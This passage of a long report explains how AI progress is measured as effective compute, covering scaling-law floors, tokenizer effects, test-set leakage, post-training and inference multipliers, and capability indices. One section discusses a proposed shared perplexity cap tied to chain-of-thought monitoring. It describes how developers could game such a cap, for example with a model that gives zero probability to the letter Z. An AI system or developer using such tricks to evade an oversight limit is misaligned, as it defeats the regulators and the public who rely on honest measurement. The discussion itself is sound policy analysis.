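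OpenAI itself could narrow the range by training a ladder of models with an old recipe and measuring each one on the same code. This would constrain the floor and the exponent together. As in the experiments of Karypis and colleagues, a fit with a higher floor would also have a higher exponent, and the two changes partly cancel. Moving from E = 0.3 and α = 0.05 to E = 0.5 and α = 0.10 lowers the estimate only from 280x to 95x. Those estimates still differ by a factor of three, and the calculation would have to extend the old recipe's curve well beyond any model trained with it.

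Estimates of the floor, E, from other text don't help, because E is a property of the dataset in the scaling law that Ho and colleagues use. The Chinchilla paper's value of 1.69 for its own text is more than twice the loss that OpenAI's models now reach on code. The only firm limit is that E must be below the lowest loss achieved by any model that wasn't trained on the test text.

The unknown floor is one of four challenges that Pachocki lists for his own metric. He expects progress to look slower as models approach the floor, while each small gain corresponds to a larger leap in intelligence. The first table row with a floor of 0.5 shows how this works for effective compute. With α = 0.05, lowering the loss from 0.91 to 0.85 takes about 24 times the compute, and lowering it from 0.76 to 0.70 takes about 190 times. The formula doesn't show whether the second step also makes a bigger difference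 to what a model can do.

### Tokenizers and the shape of the curve

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artifact of measurement. thezvi, who reports this, doubts it but considers it possible, partly because OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out set is small. A small set matters less when comparing models, because they are all tested on the same code and an unusually hard file raises every loss. The greater danger is that the set covers too narrow a range of code for the results to apply elsewhere.

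A change of tokenizer could distort the curve more directly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the cl100k tokenizer, and OpenAI switched to o200k with GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer's vocabulary is about twice as large, so it can often cover the same text with fewer, longer tokens, which raises the loss per token. thezvi notes a concern that the chart may not correct for this.

Suppose the old tokenizer splits 1,000 bytes of code into 250 tokens and the new one splits it into 240. At a loss of 0.91 per token, the total loss for the passage is 227.5. The same total over 240 tokens is 0.948 per token, so the reported loss rises by 0.038 even though the model is no worse. On the slow trend that Cotra and colleagues found, loss would fall by less than that in a year and a half. An uncorrected switch could therefore make progress in the years after GPT-4 look slower than it was. It would not explain the fall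 in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

The usual remedy is to report the loss in bits per byte, which comes to 0.328 with either tokenizer in the example. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft AI, suggested this unit in a response to OpenAI quoted by thezvi. He expects that comparisons between companies may need it because their tokenizers differ. Microsoft could skip the conversion for MAI-2 Base because it uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI.

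### Choosing the text and keeping it clean

Bits per byte do not correct for differences in training data. A developer that adds code similar to the test code to its training mixture will probably lower its loss even if the model learns nothing useful about other subjects. Patel and Han avoided this problem in their comparison of recipes and text collections by using benchmark scores instead of loss, though this made their measurements somewhat less precise.

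Pachocki acknowledges that the choice of dataset can mislead. Loss on code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on, and he suggests that general text would allow a more informative comparison with modern models. One answer is to measure loss on many kinds of text and report each result separately. Paloma, a benchmark by Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), measures loss in 546 domains of English and code, so researchers don't have to assume that results on one kind of text carry over to another. If a new training recipe lowers loss on code and on most other domains, a change in the amount of code in the training data is unlikely to explain the improvement.

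A fixed snapshot can also favour newer models. If OpenAI took the snapshot well after it trained GPT-3.5, that model had to predict calls to software libraries that did not exist when its training data ended. Later models might do better partly because their training data includes those libraries. Earlier OpenAI models may also have written some of the code, and its style may be easy for later models to predict. Testing the models on a second snapshot from a different year would show how much of the trend depends on the snapshot's date.

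A more familiar problem is leakage. If test text gets into the training data, a model can memorise it and score well without having learned to predict anything new. Suppose a model has memorised 5 percent of the test tokens, so that its loss on them is almost zero, and has a loss of 0.91 on the rest. Its average loss would be about 0.865. The improvement of 0.045 would come entirely from memorisation, but it would look like about two years of progress at the slow rate.

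Testing on private code gives some protection against leakage because the code doesn't appear on the public web. But engineers copy functions between projects, and a company may release part of its code or let its models train on related files. A developer can search the training data for passages that match the test set and remove them. It can also test the model on code its engineers wrote after the training data was collected. If the loss improves on the old test set but not on the new code, leakage is a likely cause.

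Even a clean test set becomes less reliable with repeated use, because a team that tries hundreds of changes will keep some that improve results only on that set. Using a second set only to check the final recipe reduces this risk. A shared industry test set would need the same protection, because every developer would have a reason to optimise for it.

### Lower loss and new abilities

Pachocki argues that held-out loss alone describes a wide range of progress. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, GPT-4 could make good use of written step-by-step reasoning, and models with losses below 0.8 have shown transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. He contrasts loss with benchmarks, which rarely stay useful for long. GPT-2 would score too low on most modern tests for the results to be informative, while GPT-4 already scored near the maximum on most tests from GPT-2's time.

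He also concedes that the loss does not correspond to any task people care about, and that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky said that not one person on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear when. A developer can forecast a loss of 0.70 by fitting a curve, but has no comparable way to forecast what a model with that loss will be able to do.

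Held-out loss is an average over tokens, so the same improvement can have different causes. Suppose 2 percent of the tokens in a codebase depend on difficult reasoning. If a new model lowers its loss on those tokens from 3 to 1, the average falls by 0.04. Another model might get the same 0.04 from slightly better guesses about spacing and variable names. The two would have equal effective compute by this measure, but only the first would be much better at solving hard problems.

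thezvi accepts Pachocki's account of the breakthroughs in mathematics but questions whether the lower loss caused them. Nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time, so a strong correlation would be expected anyway. OpenAI's own series contains a good reason for caution, since GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4 at almost the same loss. Much of that difference came from reasoning and other post-training, which the loss of a base model does not capture. Raschka is more impressed by how well loss still tracks models' performance in practice.

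PYMNTS, a business news site, reported a narrower objection from researchers at Google DeepMind, who said that a low score does not prove that a model is accurate. The loss rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, including their mistakes. If a common misconception appears often in the held-out text, a model that assigns it a high probability will have a lower loss than one that assigns a higher probability to the truth. Developers can still use loss to compare recipes, but they need other tests to determine what a model is good for.

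### A shared limit based on loss

OpenAI published the series partly to support Pachocki's proposal that frontier developers agree on a first limit, measured by perplexity and other metrics, and not cross it until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. They would also agree on what they have to achieve before going further. Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a developer checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He did not propose a number or a date for the first limit.

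He expects AI to do more of the research on pre-training and thinks a sudden run of fundamental advances is conceivable as soon as 2027. A limit on physical compute would do little to restrain a company that had found a much more efficient training recipe, whereas a limit on loss would apply however the company reached that loss. For this reason, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, writing in a personal capacity, considered perplexity much better than compute alone, though unsure that it is the right metric.

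In effect, such a limit caps effective compute but not physical compute. If the baseline recipe needed 10²⁸ FLOP to reach the limit, a developer with a multiplier of 10 would need 10²⁷ FLOP, and one with a multiplier of 100 would need 10²⁶. Better methods would therefore let everyone who had them reach the permitted level with less physical compute, and would let a developer that left the agreement move well past the limit very quickly.

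*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) is a response from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. One of its main objections is that under a limit on pre-training perplexity, companies would go on discovering better algorithms without using them in larger models. Someone could steal those discoveries, or a company could apply them all at once if the limit were relaxed. Larsen, Lifland and Westover would prefer an agreement that also restricted research on pre-training algorithms. They also think today's base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then help build something smarter despite the limit.

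Larsen and colleagues also point out that a developer could cheat. Companies normally want a low loss, but under a cap they would have a reason to report a high one. The paper imagines a capable model that never produces the letter Z. The model gives zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its loss becomes infinite as soon as a Z appears in the test text. An auditor would notice this trick, but a company might also switch to an unusual tokenizer, or train on data that worsened the score in a way that was hard to undo. If a developer started training its models to predict several tokens at once, it might be unclear whether the developer was gaming the metric or had found a better objective through honest research.

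Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal. They think a reasonable third party could fairly easily build a shared test set, and that developers could amend the rules as problems appeared. They worry less about the unknown floor and the weak link between loss and task performance, because those mainly affect when a limit should begin, and they think AI development should slow down now. Their argument is strongest for a temporary limit near the current level of loss. A series of limits far into the future would require a much better understanding of what each further fall in loss means.

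Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the post the most important thing the company had published in a while and hoped developers could agree on common limits. Ajeya Cotra, of METR, also welcomed it and urged other companies to publish their figures. Microsoft quickly did so, reporting with OpenAI's permission a loss of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's test set. Suleyman said Microsoft would share its progress on a common held-out set, but cautioned that its access to OpenAI's data was a special case and that a wider comparison would need other datasets.

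Anthropic has been slower to respond. By the end of November it had not published a comparable series, although thezvi and others had called on it to do so. thezvi notes that the company has said it prefers evaluations of capabilities, and that securities law may also have kept it from publishing. It had recently sold shares to the public and was in a quiet period until 14 December, during which any new figure could have created legal risk. In early December Amodei published a second essay on pacing AI development. According to thezvi in *AI #197*, it set out what he wants legislation to include and the steps Anthropic has taken on its own. The Hindustan Times questioned whether Anthropic and the developers of openly released models would accept a shared cap.

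## Counting gains from post-training, reinforcement learning and inference

Much of GPT-5.2's lead over GPT-4 came from post-training, so it did not show up in the base model's loss. A developer can count such gains by fitting the baseline curve to scores on a set of tasks instead of to losses.

### Matching scores instead of losses

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, applied this idea to what they call post-training enhancements. These include fine-tuning a model to use tools, prompting it to reason step by step, and generating many answers and picking the best. The calculation has four steps:

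1. Train a model compute-optimally with C FLOP and measure its score without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score of a model with the same training compute and the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute a model without the enhancement would need to reach that higher score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

They ran no experiments of their own. For the third step, they usually searched published results for a larger, unenhanced model that the smaller, enhanced model could match or beat. Toolformer, for example, is a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train and Toolformer about 1.5 × 10²², so the compute multiplier is more than 20.

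The figure is "more than" 20 because GPT-3 scored lower than the model with tools. Matching that score without tools would have taken more compute than GPT-3 used, but the published results included no larger model to show how much more.

| Enhancement | Task | Result | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools (Toolformer) | Facts, arithmetic, dates | 6.7 billion parameters beat 175 billion | More than 20 |
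| Tools (Toolformer) | Translation | No significant improvement | About 1 |
| A second model picks the best of 100 answers | Mathematical word problems | 6 billion beat 175 billion | More than 26 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Mathematical word problems | 62 billion beat 540 billion | About 9 |

Even a lower bound can be too high if the larger model was trained inefficiently. The last row compares two versions of Google's PaLM that trained on the same amount of text, which was far too little for the larger one. According to the Chinchilla loss equation, compute-optimal training could have closed the gap between the two models with about 3.2 times the compute, not 9 times. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that they overestimated this gain, and they found smaller gains using data from newer models.

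The multiplier also leaves out the compute needed to run the enhanced model. Training the model that picks the best answer took only about 0.05 percent of the original training compute, but generating and rating 100 answers multiplies the compute used per question by about 200.

### Scores the baseline cannot reach

A loss curve flattens slowly, but a score can run into a ceiling. Suppose the baseline's score, in percent, follows

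S(C) = 80 / (1 + (C₀ / C)^0.5)

where C₀ is the compute at which it scores 40. Some questions need a tool or a long chain of reasoning that the baseline doesn't have, so its score never passes 80. The table shows how much compute it would need, relative to C₀, to match an enhanced model.

| Enhanced model's score | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8x |
| 60% | 9x |
| 70% | 49x |
| 78% | 1,500x |
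| 80% or more | None: the baseline never gets there |

Near the ceiling, a difference of one or two points can change the multiplier by hundreds. At or above the ceiling, the multiplier is infinite or undefined.

The estimated multiplier for the same improvement can differ greatly between two mathematics tests. Davidson and colleagues estimated multipliers for Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific papers, by assuming that the baseline's score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. Fine-tuning had a multiplier of 5 on GSM8K, a set of word problems, and 1,700 on MATH, a harder set. The multipliers rose to 6 and 1.2 million when Minerva also answered each question many times and submitted its most common answer. Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates implausibly high. A very large multiplier may mean only that extra pre-training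 hardly improves the score on that test.

Fitting the baseline to very few models makes this worse. For an agent program called LATS, the baseline included only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 scored 15 points higher than GPT-3.5 on a question-answering test, with an estimated ten times the compute. LATS scored 39 points above a simpler agent, which gives a multiplier of 10^(39/15), or about 400. If GPT-4's lead had been 20 points, the multiplier would have been about 90.

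Some tasks have no curve. A language model without access to a computer can't run a chemistry experiment or install software, however much text it trains on. For these tasks, Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing one agent design with another. The baseline is then an agent, so the result no longer measures progress since bare language models.

### How much o1 gained over GPT-4o

The best-known gain that would not be reflected in pre-training loss came in 2024 with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. In a post written with staff from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI compares o1 at its high reasoning setting with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. GPT-4o scored 48 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, and o1 scored 77 percent. On difficult school mathematics, the score rose from 50 to 95 percent. OpenAI has not published how much compute the reasoning training used, but Epoch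 AI estimates that it was less than 10 percent of GPT-4o's pre-training compute.

Spending that compute on more pre-training would have helped very little. Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of 0.05, which means that 10 percent more compute lowers the loss by about half a percent.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* fits an S-shaped curve to the pre-training compute and scores of OpenAI's GPT models to express the gain from reasoning training as a compute multiplier. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times its pre-training compute to match o1. If reasoning training added 10 percent to GPT-4o's pre-training compute, o1 used 1.1 times that compute and its effective compute was 9 times, so the multiplier is about 8.2.

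A similar comparison between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave multipliers from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used its largest thinking budget, its multiplier was four times as high on competition mathematics as on science questions. Reasoning models showed essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI checked, and hardly any on tests of creative writing and of identifying where a photograph was taken. Developers can check a mathematical answer automatically and train on the result, which is much harder to do with a short story.

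These estimates contain errors in both directions. Later GPT models had better pre-training recipes as well as more compute, but the curve is fitted as if compute caused the whole improvement. This makes the baseline look too steep and the multiplier too low. On the other hand, reasoning models use far more computation on each answer, so part of the multiplier comes from longer thinking instead of better training.

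Estimates differ on how much of the gain comes from training and how much from longer thinking. Epoch AI divides the Claude gain about equally between them, which would be roughly 3x each out of a total of 10x. Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), attributes most of the gain in early reasoning models to longer thinking, by a factor of about 30 in his example. His view seems closer to the truth for the Claude models, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even with extended thinking switched off. The share Epoch credits to training therefore already includes some extra thinking.

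### Scaling curves for reinforcement learning

Researchers have begun to fit separate scaling curves to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from many graded attempts at each problem. They usually plot the model's success rate on problems kept out of training. This rate can't go above 100 percent and often levels off well below that.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, use the curve

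R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate before reinforcement learning, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 others from the same collection. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run, then continued the run to 100,000. The later results closely matched the prediction.

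This is good evidence that a stable recipe behaves predictably, but the forecast covered only a doubling of compute within a single run, a far smaller step than in OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss.

With two such curves, a developer can calculate a multiplier between two reinforcement-learning recipes as it would with loss. But changing the recipe can also move the ceiling. In one comparison, doing the model's final calculations at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. If a run with the new recipe reaches 0.55, the fitted curves imply that the old recipe could not match it with any amount of compute. The same change made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once Khatri and colleagues had made their other improvements, so the ceiling depends on the whole recipe.

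Finding the ceiling on performance from reinforcement learning takes long training runs. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that an S-shaped curve and a straight line in the logarithm of compute both fit its training runs well. Only the S-shaped curve has a ceiling, so the two must eventually give very different forecasts.

### Why the compute does not convert one for one

Adding the FLOP from reinforcement learning to the pre-training FLOP and looking up the total on the baseline curve is not a reliable way to predict a model's improvement. This method would have predicted almost no improvement for o1, and it could predict too much for a model that uses far more reinforcement learning.

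Ord uses OpenAI's charts to make a rough comparison of the gains from reinforcement-learning and inference compute. On the AIME mathematics competition, about 100 times more reinforcement-learning compute raised o1's score from roughly 33 to 66 percent. Using 100 times more inference compute raised it from roughly 20 to 80 percent, about twice the gain. Ord combines this with earlier estimates that a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute is worth a 100-fold increase in pre-training compute. On these estimates, matching 100 times more pre-training compute would take a million times more reinforcement-learning compute.

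This is consistent with the finding that o1's reasoning training produced a large gain for the compute it used. The first increases in reinforcement learning added little to total compute because developers had started from almost none. If pre-training uses 1 unit of compute and reinforcement learning uses 1 percent as much, increasing reinforcement learning tenfold raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 units, or by 9 percent. Once the two stages are equal, another tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 units.

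The exchange rate is much less certain than the argument. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis of the o1 chart, and the scores come from one kind of mathematics test. By the rule of thumb from OpenAI's charts, going from a score of 20 to 80 percent takes 10,000 times the compute. With the value of B that Khatri and colleagues fitted, about 2, going from 20 to 80 percent of the possible gain takes only about four times the compute. The two results measure different things, since the model in the Khatri experiments was trained on problems very like those in its test and was approaching a low maximum score. Developers probably can't use a single rate for every task.

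The return also depends on the pre-trained model. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), Shen, Li and colleagues studied this with chess because varying both pre-training and post-training for large language models would cost too much. They pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it got every move right. For a given amount of reinforcement learning, the pre-training loss predicted the final success rate well, and models pre-trained on more games improved faster. A language model with 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern in mathematics.

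For the 20-million-parameter chess model, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 percent as the total grew. A developer who measures separate multipliers for pre-training and reinforcement learning can't safely multiply them together, because the second depends on the first. A ladder for the whole process would need to vary the compute for both stages.

The gain also depended on the number of attempts. When Shen and colleagues allowed one attempt per puzzle, reinforcement learning helped substantially. When they allowed 16 and counted a puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeded, the larger models hardly improved, and some became slightly worse. The training had mainly made the models more reliable at puzzles they could already solve with several tries, though on hard puzzles it also led them to make correct moves they had almost never made before. The multiplier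 for the same training run could therefore be large with one attempt and close to 1 with 16.

Even the amount of compute is hard to measure. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) describes a budget that covers the number and length of the attempts, the updates to the model and the grading. Two runs with equal FLOP can divide this budget very differently. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, Khatri and colleagues put reinforcement learning at 3.75 percent of pre-training compute, while Epoch AI puts it at one-fifth. Developers may also train separate grading models or have a stronger model write training examples, and the usual total leaves out much of this compute. The omission mattered little when post-training used very little compute, but by 2025 post-training compute was growing much faster than pre-training compute.

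### Fixing the inference budget

A model's score also depends on its inference budget, the amount of compute it may use while it works. MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, estimates in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that a developer can cut training compute by a factor of 10 if it uses about 25 times as much compute for inference. A company that gave its new model 25 times as many tokens per task as the old one might therefore measure a multiplier of 10 even if its training had not improved.

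The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published the most direct evidence on this in June 2026. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, with limits of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, and also used earlier results from two sets of cybersecurity tasks. The models could submit an answer, keep working and submit again.

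AISI's research summary, *More compute, more capability*, reports that raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on two software benchmarks by about 25 percent. Most of that gain lies within the range evaluators already use. Published tests allow up to about 7 million tokens on one benchmark and 16 million on the other, and going further added only 1.3 and 0.3 percentage points in tests by McFadyen and colleagues. Larger budgets helped more where the usual limit is low. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, rose by about 12 points when the limit went from 64,000 to 5 million tokens. On a medical benchmark, extra tokens hardly helped.

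Newer models generally gained more from a larger token budget, so the budget affects estimates of progress as well as individual scores. AISI measured the length of cybersecurity task, in human working time, that a model could complete 80 percent of the time. For the best recent models, this length rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. Over the past year, the trend in task length was about 60 percent steeper at the larger budget.

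The effect on a compute multiplier can be large. In this invented example, giving the baseline ten times more training compute adds 15 points at either budget.

| Tokens for old model | Tokens for new model | Old score | New score | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 million | 40 | 46 | 2.5x |
| 10 million | 10 million | 50 | 62 | 6.3x |
| 1 million | 10 million | 40 | 62 | 29x |

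The first two rows are both fair comparisons, but they serve different purposes. A company with many customers may care most about the smaller budget because it pays for every answer. A safety evaluator has more reason to use the larger one, since an attacker may be willing to spend heavily on a single task. The last row mixes a gain from training with a gain from spending more on each answer.

A fair comparison gives both models the same tools, number of attempts and feedback, as well as the same token limit. McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submissions added 25 points on Humanity's Last Exam when the model was told whether each answer was correct, but only 9 points when it wasn't.

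A developer could publish the multiplier at several budgets, but older models may not be able to use the larger budgets. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the two oldest models stopped improving earlier as the budget grew, while most of the newer ones kept improving. If the whole baseline ladder levels off, its curve may never reach the new model's score, and the multiplier again has no finite value.

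## How estimates from capability indices differ

Outsiders usually can't test a company's base models on held-out text or retrain its old recipes. They can see how its released models score on public benchmarks, and for some of those models they know or can estimate the training compute. From this they can estimate effective compute in three steps:

1. Combine the benchmark scores into a capability index, a single number for each model.
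2. Work out how much the index rises with training compute when the recipe stays the same.
3. Use that rate to convert a model's index score into compute.

The best-documented version is in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). Google DeepMind paid for the work, and two of its researchers took part. The rest of the team was at Epoch AI, which maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), an updated index based on the same method.

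### Combining benchmarks into one number

No single benchmark can compare models from many different years. GPT-2 would score zero on FrontierMath, and o1 and o3 would probably both score close to 100 percent on WinoGrande, a 2019 benchmark of common sense. But many models have scores on several benchmarks. If some have scores on an easy benchmark and a medium one, and others have scores on the medium one and a hard one, researchers can use the overlaps to put all the benchmarks and models on one scale.

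Ho and colleagues assume that the score of model m on benchmark b follows

score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how steeply the score rises with capability. The S-shaped function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) keeps the score between 0 and 100 percent. A model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. In their results, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 at its high reasoning setting. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 1.60 and a slope of 2, GPT-4 would score 50 percent and GPT-5 would score 89 percent.

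A program finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best match the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs were missing. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, because shifting or stretching the whole scale would not change any predicted score. Ho and colleagues set them by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, the most capable models improved by about 0.55 points a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67.

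A single capability score can't describe a model that is much better at some tasks than at others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its score predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. A company that concentrates on coding will get a lower estimate of effective compute from an index with many vision tests than from one with few. The weight a benchmark gets in an index is also partly accidental. Splitting one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would roughly double its influence without changing any questions.

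### From index points to compute

Ho and colleagues relate capability to training compute F, in FLOP, with a straight line in the logarithm of compute:

C_m = k · ln F_m + b

Here k is the gain in capability from more compute with a fixed recipe, and b is the quality of the recipe. If b_base is the quality of the baseline recipe, the compute that recipe would need to match model m is

effective compute = exp((C_m − b_base) / k)

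A recipe that raises b by Δb has a compute multiplier of exp(Δb/k). The calculation is the same as for small runs, except that an index score replaces the loss and the baseline recipe's line replaces the baseline scaling curve.

Estimating k is difficult because a line fitted through all the models would count some of the gains from better recipes as gains from compute, as Epoch AI's curve for the GPT models did. Ho and colleagues therefore used families of models that share a recipe and differ in size. After leaving out distilled models, which learn partly from a larger model's output, they had enough data for only three families, all from Meta, with four models each. The average value of k was 0.168, so multiplying compute by ten adds about 0.39 points.

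With that k, they calculated b for the most capable models of each period and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. The central estimate of the yearly efficiency gain is then

exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

Results from the separate families range from no gain to 50x a year. As an illustration, the last column of the table applies the same formula to the 1.05-point difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues did not publish this calculation.

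| Source of k | k | Efficiency gain per year | Increase in effective compute, GPT-4 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5x (2x to 10x) | 340x |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4x (1x to 10x) | 190x |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20x (7x to 50x) | 6,300x |
| Average | 0.168 | 6x (1x to 50x) | 520x |

A small k means extra compute adds little capability, so better recipes must account for more of the observed progress. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the value for LLaMA 3.1 but had no strong reason to exclude it. They also looked at the models with the best recipes of their time, whether or not these were the most capable. Their central estimate for that group was 9x a year, with a range of 3x to 40x.

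Other ways of analysing the same index give quite different answers:

- A line through every model with a compute estimate gives k = 0.22 and a gain of 2.7x a year among the most capable models. This is probably too low, because of the bias described above.
- A regression on compute and release date together gives about 20x. Compute and better methods have grown side by side, so the regression has trouble telling them apart.
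- Comparing models of similar capability, to see how much less compute the later ones used, gives anything from 2x to 400x a year, with a median of about 10x.

Direct comparisons of this kind can produce very inaccurate estimates. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that fivefold gain as a monthly trend would imply that efficiency improves by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year.

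The index is much steadier than these conversions. When Ho and colleagues dropped random groups of benchmarks and refitted the index 100 times, yearly progress stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 points in 95 percent of cases. But small errors in the index still matter, because estimated compute grows exponentially with it. To look for signs that developers tune their models to certain tests, the team compared capabilities on benchmarks that leading developers report with capabilities on benchmarks that they don't. Scores were 0.12 points higher on the reported benchmarks. The difference was not statistically significant, but with k = 0.168 it would equal a factor of 2 in compute.

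The central estimates are reasonably consistent. If better recipes add 0.297 of the 0.55 points a year, growth in training compute must account for the other 0.253. With k = 0.168, that requires training compute to grow about 4.5x a year, close to the 4.2x used in Anthropic's 2024 policy. The full 0.55 points correspond to 26x yearly growth in effective compute, compared with Anthropic's 35x. This is only a weak check, since Anthropic took most of its inputs from Epoch AI. The formula gives a new recipe the same multiplier at every scale, because Ho and colleagues had too little data to test whether k had changed.

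### Comparing the two methods

| | Scaling ladders | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Controlled experiments that change the recipe | Releases that differ in many ways at once |
| Baseline | One fixed recipe | A line fitted to a mix of models that changes as data arrive |
| Training compute | Known exactly | Published for some models, estimated for others |
| Yardstick | Usually pre-training loss | Benchmark scores of the finished product |
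| Models included | All of the developer's own, including failures | Released models only |
| Largest uncertainty | Extending the baseline curve to full scale | The value of k |

Consider a company that trains a new model with 3 times the compute of its last one. The new pre-training recipe has a compute multiplier of 2, and better post-training raises benchmark scores by as much as another 4x in compute would. Assume that these gains multiply. A count based on pre-training loss leaves out post-training:

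3 × 2 = 6x

An index of finished products includes it:

3 × 2 × 4 = 24x

Both figures are correct. The base model is as good as one trained with the old recipe on 6 times the compute, and the product scores as well on benchmarks as the old recipe would have with 24 times the compute. On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, a 24x gain is worth 0.168 × ln 24, or 0.53 points, which is nearly a year of progress at the frontier. The 6x gain alone would be worth 0.30 points.

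An outsider sees only the 0.53-point gain and can't tell how much came from compute and how much from efficiency. Dividing the 24x gain in effective compute by the threefold increase in compute gives an efficiency gain of 8x. An outsider who mistakenly thought compute had risen sixfold would calculate 4x. The 24x would stay the same because it is calculated from the scores, not from the new model's compute. But it does depend on k, and the same 0.53 points convert to about 14x with LLaMA 2's value and about 86x with LLaMA 3.1's.

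Relying on released models can introduce other errors. A developer may keep its best model private for months, but an index dates the model by its release. The benchmark scores also come from tests that used different prompts and amounts of inference compute. When a model had several results on a benchmark, Ho and colleagues took the highest, so some of the measured progress may come from more inference compute.

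Distilled models also complicate these estimates, because their compute figures leave out the larger model's training and companies often don't disclose distillation. Ho and colleagues suggest that even o3, which counted as a frontier model, might be partly distilled from GPT-4.5. When they added the known distilled models back, their central estimate changed only slightly, from about 6x to 5x a year.

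### Estimates from perplexities and from MMLU-Pro

The main earlier estimate comes from a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, which used published perplexities rather than finished products. It found an efficiency gain of about 3x a year, so the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every seven and a half months. Loss misses most of what post-training adds, which could explain why the newer index gives 6x. But 3x is also well inside the index's range of 1x to 50x, so the difference between the central figures is too uncertain to use as a measure of post-training.

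Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, asked how much of the progress is common to the whole industry and how much belongs to particular companies. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, excluding reasoning models, and used scores on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in many subjects. Their equation for a model's score y, corrected for lucky guesses, is

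ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β · log₁₀ C + δ + ν + ε

C is the training compute, δ depends on the period in which the model came out, ν depends on the company that made it, and ε is the remainder for the individual model. Each of the last three terms can be converted into a compute multiplier. For example, a period effect of δ corresponds to a multiplier of 10^(δ/β). With β = 0.789 and δ = 0.692 for the last period, the multiplier is 7.5. By this measure, an average developer in early 2023 would have needed 7.5 times as much compute to match a score from late 2024.

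The middles of those two periods are about 19 months apart, so the gain is roughly 3.5x a year, close to the figure from perplexities. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all of the measured shared progress came between the first and middle periods. The middle period, from late 2023 to mid-2024, has a δ of 0.702, slightly higher than the last period's.

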